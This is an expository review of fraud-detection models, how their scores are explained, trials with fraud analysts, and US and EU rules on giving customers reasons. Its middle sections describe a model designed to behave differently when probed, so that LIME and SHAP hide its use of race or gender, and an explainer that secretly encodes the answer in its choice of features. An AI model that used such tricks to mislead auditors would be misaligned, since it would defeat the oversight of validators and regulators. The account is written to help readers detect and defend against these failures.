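The trial compares XGBoost on engineered features with a complex model on engineered features plus two kinds of learned representation. Neither model is interpretable, so the trial doesn't measure how much fraud detection is lost by staying interpretable. Ant didn't test a scorecard, which would probably have caught less fraud than XGBoost did.

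### Which inputs the gain came from

Ant also trained versions of the model with different inputs on a separate offline sample. Average precision is low throughout because fraud is rare.

| Inputs | Average precision | Recall at a 0.5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 0.65% | 0.72% |
| Engineered features only | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Engineered features and graph | 1.06% | 1.79% |
| Sequences only | 2.46% | 4.25% |
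| Sequences and graph | 2.49% | 4.36% |
| Sequences and engineered features | 2.94% | 5.53% |
| All three | 3.89% | 10.08% |

Payment sequences contributed most. On their own they reached three times the average precision of the engineered features, and removing them from the full model cut its average precision by almost three-quarters.

Adding the engineered features to sequences and the graph still raised average precision from 2.49% to 3.89% and more than doubled recall. The graph added almost nothing to sequences alone, but it added a lot when the engineered features were included. These differences are uncertain because the results varied considerably between runs. For instance, the recall of 10.08% has a standard deviation of 3.24 percentage points.

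The row for engineered features alone is misleading. The model caught 0.33% of fraud in a 0.5% budget, less than the 0.5% that picking payments at random would catch. Engineered features can do much better than that, since XGBoost caught 7.39% of fraud with them in the live trial, though on different data. The offline result is probably so low because Ant used the foundation model's own neural component for these features, and that component works poorly by itself. The comparison of 0.81% with 2.46% therefore exaggerates the advantage of sequences over features an analyst can design.

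Two other studies found large gains from sequences. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer on payments and online banking activity at HSBC, with up to about 500 past events per customer. The model ranked later payments by fraud risk better than logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM did. The bank had removed most of the genuine payments to hide its true fraud rate, so 43% of the test payments were fraudulent. The AUC-PR is therefore no guide to live performance, although the AUC-ROC should be roughly unaffected.

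In *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), XGBoost had an AUC-ROC of 0.74 on aggregated features. Transformers that processed logins and transactions as streams of events scored more than 0.25 higher, close to the maximum of 1. One of the transformers raised 241 false alarms among 1.5 million users. Real fraud labels arrive late and are partly wrong, so these nearly perfect scores suggest that the data were much cleaner than live traffic, which makes the size of the gap poor evidence of what a bank would gain.

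### Does the data explain the gap?

These results suggest that the accuracy gap depends mainly on what data the model receives, and much less on whether its inputs are readable or learned. If so, readable and learned encodings of the same columns should perform about equally, and adding or removing data should change accuracy more.

The evidence mostly fits this rule. Replacing embeddings with tiers lowered AUC-ROC by 0.0064. In Uddin's governance paper, removing 34 columns that describe connections between accounts lowered it by 0.0294, over four times as much. At Ant, adding sequences to the other inputs almost quadrupled average precision. The rule also holds when the engineered features draw on more data, as in the Revolut money-laundering model that beat PRAGMA.

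But data can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression and LightGBM received the same 218 columns and still differed by 0.30 in AUC-PR. The scorer matters when the fraud lies in combinations of columns that nobody has built features for. Visa's results also suggest this, since its transformer improved on the deployed system by more than twice as much as a recurrent network given the same raw payments. A readable model can close the gap with more complex models by adding a learned correction. The residual scorecard did this on credit data and matched XGBoost, but most of its scores were then hard to explain.

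Ant's analysis of its own model suggests that an analyst could capture some of the value of payment histories with named features, though how much is harder to establish. The researchers examined a group of payment histories that the model had placed close together, mostly from people trying to get round the fraud controls. After a refusal, 95.6% of the next attempts in this group were at the same merchant, compared with 70.7% elsewhere. The median gap between attempts was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours elsewhere.

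An analyst could turn both facts, whether the last attempt failed at this merchant and how many minutes ago, into engineered features in an afternoon. The learned model was still useful because it showed the researchers where to look. Ant doesn't report how XGBoost performs with features like these, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between 7.39% and 29.79% comes from patterns that can't be described simply and how much comes from patterns that nobody had yet described.

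## Whether separate explanations are true to the score and help reviewers

Nobody can follow the calculation inside a model like Ant International's, so a firm that wants that accuracy needs a separate method to explain the model's output. This is safe only if the explanations describe what the model computed, and worthwhile only if they help reviewers make better or faster decisions. Rudin objected that a separate explanation can never fully match the model. Researchers have since found several ways in which explanations can differ from what the model computed, and others have tested explanations with professional fraud analysts.

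### A model designed to hide its reasons

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on scoring altered copies of a payment, and many of these copies couldn't exist. One copy of the headphones order might keep the four payments in the past hour but give the card a total spend of zero for the day. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this weakness to build a model that behaves one way on real cases and another way on the copies:

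e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

The owner wants to use f, a biased model, and ψ is a harmless one. A detector trained on real cases and altered copies chooses which model handles each input. Real people therefore get their decisions from f, while the explanation method mostly receives the output of ψ.

In the tests, f used only race or gender. The table shows how often the explanation did not rank that feature first when ψ used a single harmless feature, and how often the model built to fool SHAP matched f's output on real cases.

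| Data | Hidden feature | Lost first place in LIME | Lost first place in SHAP | Same answer as f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS criminal risk | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates by community | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool because its shares have to add up to the score, which tends to spread them over several features. With two harmless features in ψ, race dropped out of first place in only 67% of the COMPAS cases. Fooling SHAP also had a drawback for the owner, because the combined model often gave different predictions from f, while the version that fooled LIME always matched f.

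The attack matters most to a bank that buys scores from a vendor and can only send queries. A bank that explains its own boosted trees has no reason to deceive itself, and path-dependent TreeSHAP works from the trees directly instead of scoring altered inputs. A model validator should therefore ask a vendor for the model itself. Varying the reference set that SHAP uses isn't enough, because the attack worked as well with 5 or 15 reference points as with the 10 it was designed for, and better when every reference value was zero. Researchers were still working on the problem six years later, when *SHLIME* (2025) proposed a defence.

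A model that was not designed to mislead can have a milder version of the same fault. It was never trained on impossible payments, so its output on them is arbitrary, and some of that arbitrariness ends up in the explanation.

### Different methods, different reasons

Explanation methods also contradict one another when nobody is trying to deceive. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

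Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to develop several measures of disagreement. Suppose one method ranks a payment's amount, new device and merchant type as the top three features behind its score, and another ranks the new device, the amount and the time since the last payment. Feature agreement is the share of top features the two methods have in common, here two out of three. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, so here it is zero. Sign agreement counts only shared features that push the score in the same direction.

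The researchers then compared six methods on several datasets. On a neural network for the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On a news classifier, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

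Explanation methods also give different results on fraud models. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) applied three methods to a random forest in use at an online retailer and kept the six strongest of its 111 features for each payment. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an older method for trees, shared 53.0% of their features, LIME and SHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%, or between one and two of the six.

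Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME describes how the score changes among similar payments, while SHAP divides up the gap between this score and the average. But an analyst sees only a list headed "reasons" and doesn't know which of these it describes. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 academics and practitioners, in 86% of the responses participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

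The reason a firm gives a customer can therefore depend on which software the firm installed. It can also depend on which explanation the firm prefers, so a validator should make the firm choose its method before anyone sees the results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would save analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree on a misleading reason.

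### What the proofs rule out

Mathematicians have shown that attributions can mislead even without sampling error or impossible payments. Suppose a score depends only on the amount, and the four amounts in the table are equally common.

| Amount | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | 10 | 10 |
| €100 | 40 | 90 |
| €150 | 60 | 60 |
| €200 | 90 | 40 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

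For a payment of €150, SHAP assigns +10 to the amount in both models, because the score is 60 and the average score is 50. If the customer had spent €100 instead, the score would be 40 in model A and 90 in model B. A reviewer who sees only "amount, +10" can't tell whether the smaller payment would score lower or higher.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. It covers every method whose shares add up to the score and which, when a model is a sum of separate effects, gives each input the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference case. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to a small change in one input. There are always two models that respond in those two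 ways and still get the same attribution for that input. For a test that uses only the attribution, this gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behavior the model has, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behavior as absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

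The theorem describes worst cases and assumes a model flexible enough to fit at least lines with bends. It doesn't apply to linear models, so it doesn't undermine a scorecard's points. Boosted trees produce steps instead of bent lines, so the formal statement doesn't directly cover them, but the example above is still relevant because models A and B could each be a small tree.

To see whether such failures are common in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input to raise the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and the model's gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

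This undermines two common uses of attributions. A customer who gets "amount" as a reason code can't infer that a smaller order would go through, and a validator can't infer from a near-zero attribution for nationality that the model ignores nationality. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this kind of inference about its patient criteria.

They propose querying the model directly by changing the input and scoring the case again, as often as necessary. A fraud team can do this quickly, since a boosted-tree model can score a hundred variants of a payment in under a millisecond. But when the program lowers the amount, it also has to update the derived features, such as the day's total and the ratio to the card's average. Otherwise the test again scores impossible payments.

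Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values for a different reason. One of their examples has four yes-or-no inputs, and the output is 1 if the first input is "no" and exactly one of the other three is "yes". When all four are "no", the output is 0. Changing the first input would leave the output at 0, while changing any one of the others would make it 1. The exact Shapley value is 0.17 for the first input and −0.12 for each of the others, so the input with the largest value is the only one that couldn't have changed the result by itself.

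The arithmetic is sound. If nothing is known about a case and all combinations are equally likely, the expected output is 3/16. Learning that the first answer is "no" doubles it to 3/8. The Shapley value averages this gain with cases where the other answers are already known and the first adds nothing. It is a reasonable measure of which facts moved the estimate but a poor guide to what would have changed the decision. Marques-Silva and Huang treat what would have changed the decision as the question that matters, and call the whole approach flawed. Customers and analysts usually do want that question answered, but this is more a reason to label attributions properly than to ban them.

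They also counted how often this happens across all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no inputs whose output varies. An input that plays no part in guaranteeing the output outranked one that does in about 10% of cases, and it ranked first in about 0.2%. Most of these functions look nothing like a fraud model, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens with real payments. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to any number of yes-or-no inputs, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input that matters can get a share of zero.

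*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate shares for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that shares for whole groups can work. In the two-flag example, device and amount would get a single share together, instead of the pair's effect being divided between them.

### Explainers that pass on the answer in code

Some firms train a second network to produce explanations because this is faster than calculating attributions for each case. Such a network can learn to do well in training without giving good explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and picks the few parts that matter, and a predictor must give the answer from those parts alone. If the predictor does well, the selected parts seem to be a good explanation.

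One such method, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, which can't hold enough information for that. The selector identified the digit from the full image and encoded it in its choice of pixel, and the predictor learned to decode that choice. A selector for payment histories could do the same by highlighting the oldest payment whenever it detects fraud and the second oldest whenever it doesn't. An analyst would then see the oldest payment as the reason for an alert, even if it had nothing to do with the fraud.

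To catch this, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator on randomly chosen parts of each input, so that the choice of parts reveals nothing about the label. They then measure the evaluator's accuracy on the parts that the selector picked. L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The accuracy of their own method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random parts from the start, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

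The jointly trained methods also tended to leave out inputs that determine which other inputs matter. In three artificial datasets, one input determined which formula applied. The jointly trained methods selected that input in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it. A fraud model might judge cheques and instant transfers on different features, and an explanation with this fault would list the right features for a cheque but leave out the payment type.

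TreeSHAP has no selector, so it can't have this problem. The concept network that Feedzai trained to imitate LightGBM might, because it sets its concept weights separately for each payment. If "suspicious device" has a prediction of 0.9 and "suspicious items" has 0.1, weights of 0.625 and 0.375 give a score of 0.6, and other weights can give any score between 0.1 and 0.9. The network can therefore match LightGBM's score on that payment even if LightGBM never used the device, so its 91.4% fidelity is weak evidence that its explanations show what LightGBM used.

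### How firms can limit the damage

People who use post-hoc explanations can reply that TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly, without sampling error, so the same model and payment always give the same reasons. This improves on LIME and Kernel SHAP, but the proofs still apply because they cover exact values.

Using a fixed reference set and recording it with each explanation lets a validator compare this month's reasons with last month's. This doesn't show that the set was the right choice, and a different set would give different shares.

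A firm can also test an explanation's stability by recalculating it with a different sample or a slightly different payment, and hold back any reason that drops out of the list. Many of TimeSHAP's smaller reasons would probably fail, given how much its event shares varied between runs. The check has to vary everything that could change the explanation, including the random seed. Jesus and colleagues fixed LIME's seed, which makes a result repeatable but hides how much it would otherwise vary. A cheating selector could still pass every stability check, because it produces the same code each time.

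An attribution can be a useful lead even if it isn't proof. An analyst who sees "new device" can look up the customer's devices, and a wrong lead wastes a minute. A validator who certifies that a model ignores nationality, or a bank that gives a customer the reason for a refusal in writing, has no such follow-up check. For them, testing the model directly is much safer than relying on a list of attribution shares. A trial can measure whether leads help analysts.

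### The 2021 trial with fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues, most of them at Feedzai, ran such a trial with three professional analysts who already used the retailer's fraud system. The analysts reviewed 1,300 payments whose scores fell between the automatic cut-offs, half of them fraudulent by design. They first saw only the payment data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and the six strongest features from one of three explanation methods, coloured red or green according to their effect on the score.

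| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy to about chance level, and the explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. The researchers concluded that analysts were slightly more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but less accurate than with the data alone. However, the drop in accuracy was significant only at the 10% level, and none of the gains from explanations was significant.

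The analysts found LIME the least helpful for speeding up their reviews, probably because its explanations hardly varied. One feature appeared in 90% of them, so analysts could learn little from it about any particular alert.

### The 2022 trial, which reversed the result

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the trial with the same retailer and the same three analysts, on payments the analysts hadn't seen. To make the trial more like the analysts' real work, they used the true fraud rate for uncertain payments, 15%, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Each condition covered 500 payments.

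They also measured the money lost. Approving a $100 fraud counts as a $300 loss, which includes fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Refusing a genuine $100 payment counts as an $80 loss, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer worth $300. They report the total loss as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

Two new conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed useless ones, such as the last two digits of the IP address.

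| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
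| With useless features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down and did not significantly improve any measure, and showing random features worked about as well as showing real ones. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss. An analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table, but would lose roughly 13% of the revenue if frauds were the same size as other payments.

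Most of the time saved by the score came from fewer referrals. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment an analyst referred, and the share of referred payments fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. For TreeSHAP, about 10 of the extra 16 seconds were time the analysts themselves spent on the payment.

Several things had changed since 2021, so we can't tell from the trials which one reversed the result. The fraud rate is a likely cause. Analysts used to seeing 15% fraud approve most payments, which makes them look much worse than they are when half the sample is fraud.

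The 2022 trial isn't conclusive either. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so the gap between catching 49% with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP is about eight frauds, and the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP as the first explanation and the random and useless features last, by which time they may have learned to ignore the panel. All the payments had uncertain model scores, and explanations are probably least informative for such cases.

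In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that ignoring explanations that made no sense had made them faster, while another carefully checked each one. They wanted explanations they could easily check against the payment data, and a record of how accurate past explanations had been. A firm could provide both with little work, for instance by linking "four payments in the past hour" to the four payments. On the present evidence, a firm should show analysts the score and add a panel of attributions only after testing it on the firm's own alerts.

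### Confidence without better decisions

The greater danger is over-reliance, where people accept a model's output when they should question it. In the 2021 trial, analysts caught less fraud once they saw the score, which is consistent with over-reliance, but the 2022 trial showed no such drop.

Explanations had a clearer effect on how sure the analysts felt. In the 2022 trial, they were certain of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% with TreeSHAP explanations, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Their decisions were no better with explanations, and they referred just as many cases to a senior colleague. They could tell good explanations from bad ones, since they gave random and useless ones lower marks, but this made no difference to their results either.

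A firm that surveys its analysts about a new explanation tool may therefore get misleadingly positive results. This applies to OCBC's language-model narratives, since the evidence that they save effort comes from feedback sessions with analysts. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) describes an experiment that varies an AI system's accuracy and whether it provides explanations, and measures how far people trust it. Trust is worth measuring, but the analysts' behavior in 2022 suggests that researchers also have to count correct decisions.

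Readable models carry a similar risk. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people using a supposedly interpretable model could be worse at noticing its mistakes.

### Why false alarms look convincing

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of limited help to reviewers clearing alerts, because it describes why the score is high, and false alarms have high scores too. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* tests four models on the ULB card payments, each set to flag at most 1% of genuine payments. The models caught 79% to 83% of the fraud, but even the most precise one, logistic regression, raised about four false alarms for every fraud.

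They then tested whether explanations of real fraud were more concentrated by calculating how much of each explanation came from its three strongest features. The average was about 54% for true alerts and 55% for false ones, so an analyst can't treat an explanation dominated by three features as a sign that the alert is true.

The measure covers only how concentrated the reasons are, so true and false alerts might still differ in which features appear. Most of the ULB features are also anonymous. But the result is unsurprising, because genuine payments with high scores usually resemble fraud. If a customer buys an expensive camera using a new phone, the amount and the device are the true reasons for the score, and a faithful explanation will include both. To clear the payment, the analyst needs a fact that the model didn't have, such as the customer's answer on the telephone.

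## Who must be given reasons, and what disclosure gives away

On that call, the customer will probably ask why the bank stopped the payment. Researchers often assume that the law requires an explanation that only an interpretable model can provide. Uddin, for example, argues in the governance paper that an accurate fraud model "is not deployable from a regulatory perspective" in American banks if its decisions can't be explained.

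None of the main American or European rules requires an interpretable fraud model. Some do require reasons, but they differ in who must receive them and how detailed the reasons must be.

### Reasons for American bank supervisors

Uddin relies heavily on SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on how banks should control the risk of wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other main bank supervisors, replaced it. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

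Under this guidance, the bank's own validators and ultimately its supervisors receive reasons, but customers do not. Validators check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, and compare its outputs with what later happened. For some models, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than studying the theory. A post-hoc explanation can therefore be part of validation, but it isn't required.

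The guidance isn't binding either. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or broken laws. The agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They don't state a preference for simple models, but they treat complexity as raising a model's inherent risk, so a bank with a large neural network should expect more validation work than one with a scorecard.

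The guidance's definition of a model leaves out deterministic rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression therefore counts as a model, while several hundred hand-written blocking rules probably don't, even though nobody may be able to follow how they work together. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, so it doesn't cover language models that write narratives for analysts. The accounting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones.

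A bank that buys its fraud scores from a vendor may never see the vendor's code or data. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results.

### When an American lender owes the customer a reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders that refuse credit to tell applicants why, in what lenders call an adverse-action notice. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision, with either the specific reasons for a refusal or a notice of the right to ask for them. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

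Most blocked purchases fall outside this duty. According to the eCFR, the online text of American federal regulations, refusing to authorise a transaction at the point of sale is not adverse action unless the refusal amounts to closing or worsening that customer's account, or denies an application for a higher limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.2*, gives heavy use of a credit card in a short time that suggests fraud as a reason to decline without a notice. Four payments in an hour would fit this example well. A debit card payment is further outside the rule because it involves no credit.

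A lender that refuses an application for a new credit card because it suspects a stolen identity seems to owe the applicant a notice, since the exclusions in Regulation B do not include suspected fraud.

The notice can be short. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against them, so a reason such as "length of residence" is enough. But the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.

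The commentary also covers decisions made in stages. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score. If the score fell in a middle band and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's review. If one factor triggers automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor. If a hybrid system applies a rule only above a certain score, a notice that cited only the rule would therefore probably be inadequate.

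To choose the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example, where more points mean lower risk.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 10 | 30 | 18 |
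| Phone number matches name | 15 | 28 | 27 |

The largest shortfall is 20 points for time at address when the comparison is with all applicants, and 12 points for the phone number when it is with those who just passed. Either reason would be lawful.

For a scorecard with independent inputs, SHAP gives the same ranking as the method that uses all applicants, because both measure how far each input moves the score from its average. Boosted trees have no separate points for each factor, so SHAP values are an obvious substitute. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar", but this is hard to test without points to compare. A post-hoc explanation can probably meet the rule if the lender can show that the explanation's reasons are accurate.

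The CFPB once went further, telling lenders in a 2022 circular that they couldn't use complex algorithms if this prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. This circular is probably the best support for Uddin's claim, though Uddin describes it as mainly about disparate impact, meaning practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another. In a second circular, the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms if these didn't match their actual reasons.

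The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons remains because it is in Regulation B itself. However, a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 expressly removed the regulation's disparate-impact test, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

Another part of Regulation B may be harder for a black box to satisfy. The CFPB allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, but not to count an elderly applicant's age against them. The fraud models at OCBC and Feedzai flagged older customers more often. An American lender that used such a model to refuse credit applications would need to know whether age raised or lowered each score. Attributions don't reliably show this, so the lender would have to change the age and score the application again.

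### European data protection and payment law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if national or EU law authorises them. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring as one use such a law might authorise. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

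Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified these rights. The first, case C-634/21 in December 2023, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

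The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. It probably also limits how far a bank can rely on having a person in the process, since an analyst who almost always follows the score adds little human judgment.

In the second ruling, C-203/22 in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

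That is a counterfactual, so a post-hoc explanation can probably meet the standard, though a list of SHAP values alone can't reliably do so. A scorecard's full table of points would also fall short if an ordinary customer couldn't understand it.

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive matters more for everyday declines because it applies whether or not the decision significantly affects the customer. A bank that refuses a payment order must notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake behind the refusal. A bank that blocks a card must also give its reasons, unless doing so would compromise security or break another law. The directive doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be, so a short, true phrase drawn from a post-hoc explanation should be enough.

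### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The AI Act puts heavier duties on AI systems for uses it lists as high-risk. The list includes credit scoring, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) limit the exception to systems whose main intended use is fraud detection, but allow it even if a lender also uses the output in a credit assessment.

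Scoring card payments isn't a credit assessment, so it would be outside this category even without the exception. The exception matters mainly for checks on loan applications, such as spotting forged payslips. It doesn't protect every use of a fraud score:

- A public authority's system that flags possible fraud in sickness-benefit claims is high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop the payment.
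- Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, but they are outside the credit category unless the bank also intends them for credit scoring.
- The law firm William Fry notes that there is no equivalent exception for the pricing and risk assessment of life and health insurance.

These guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duties themselves to the listed uses from 2 December 2027. For most systems already in service by then, the duties will apply only after a significant change in design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

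The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems. A payment-fraud score outside that category doesn't trigger this right, so the Act doesn't entitle anyone to a reason when such a score leads to a declined payment.

### One customer, several answers

Suppose a bank in Ireland refuses payments that score 75 or more, and the €180 headphones order scores 80. The cardholder placed the order herself, on a new phone, after three small purchases in the same hour. She asks why the payment failed.

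Under the Payment Services Directive, the bank should tell her promptly that it refused the payment and, if it can, why. A useful answer would be that it didn't recognise the phone and that the card had been used unusually often, so she should confirm the purchase in the bank's app and try again. She could then buy the headphones, which a ranking of 280 features wouldn't help her do.

If a customer makes a GDPR request after one failed order, the bank can reasonably argue that the failure didn't affect her significantly. That argument would be much weaker if an automatic block had left her without access to her salary for two weeks. The bank might then tell her that the same order from her usual phone would have gone through, but it would have to test this first. It would also have to offer a review by someone with the authority to lift the block.

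Her rights would change with the type of payment and the country.

| What happened | What the customer is owed |
|---|---|
| American credit card refused at a shop for suspected fraud | No notice under Regulation B |
| American debit card refused | No notice under Regulation B, since there is no credit |
| American credit card application refused for suspected identity fraud | The principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them, within 30 days |
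| Payment refused by a bank in the EU | Notice, reasons if possible, and a way to correct mistakes |
| EU account frozen automatically for weeks | Probably also human review and an explanation under the GDPR |
| Order refused by an EU shop's own fraud tool | Usually no reason, because the shop isn't providing the payment service |

The law therefore gives the least right to an explanation in the most common case, when a legitimate customer's card is declined at the checkout. A bank may still want to explain, since the customer might otherwise switch to another card permanently.

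### What a thief does with a published rule

The case against giving reasons is that thieves read them too. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Strategic Classification*. In their model, a firm publishes a decision rule and people then change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. Someone with features x chooses the new features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is the benefit a person would get from the decision made on their new features y, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing their features from x to y. The firm should therefore choose the rule that works best after people react to it, which may differ from the rule that best fits past data.

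Suppose an online shop finds that gift-card fraud comes mostly from accounts less than 30 days old, and announces that it will refuse gift-card orders from them. A thief expects to make €60 from each fraud, and keeping a fake account plausible costs €1 a day. The thief would wait up to 60 days, so a 30-day rule stops only thieves who didn't plan ahead. To deter the others, the shop would have to require accounts to be more than 60 days old. It would then refuse honest customers whose accounts are between 30 and 60 days old, even though few frauds came from accounts of that age before the announcement.

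If the shop instead refused orders from browsers set to a foreign language, a thief could change the setting with almost no effort, so no version of that rule would work once it was published. Hardt and colleagues found that the best rule is hard to compute in general, but they gave an efficient method for a family of cost functions that includes the one in the account example.

In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe how people game algorithms and how the algorithms' operators respond. It matters how easily people can change a feature without changing what it is meant to measure. A fraudster can easily change browser settings, the order amount or the time of day, but would find it much harder to fake five years of ordinary payments on a card or a phone number held for a decade.

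How easily a thief can change a feature is a more useful guide to disclosure than whether the model is readable. A bank gives little away by telling someone that the card has a short history, because a thief can't quickly lengthen it. But knowing that orders under €150 pass helps a thief, whether the cut-off came from a scorecard or was found by querying a neural network. Rules based on features that are hard to fake can also disadvantage honest newcomers, such as immigrants and young people, who can't quickly build a long history either.

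### Learning from declines

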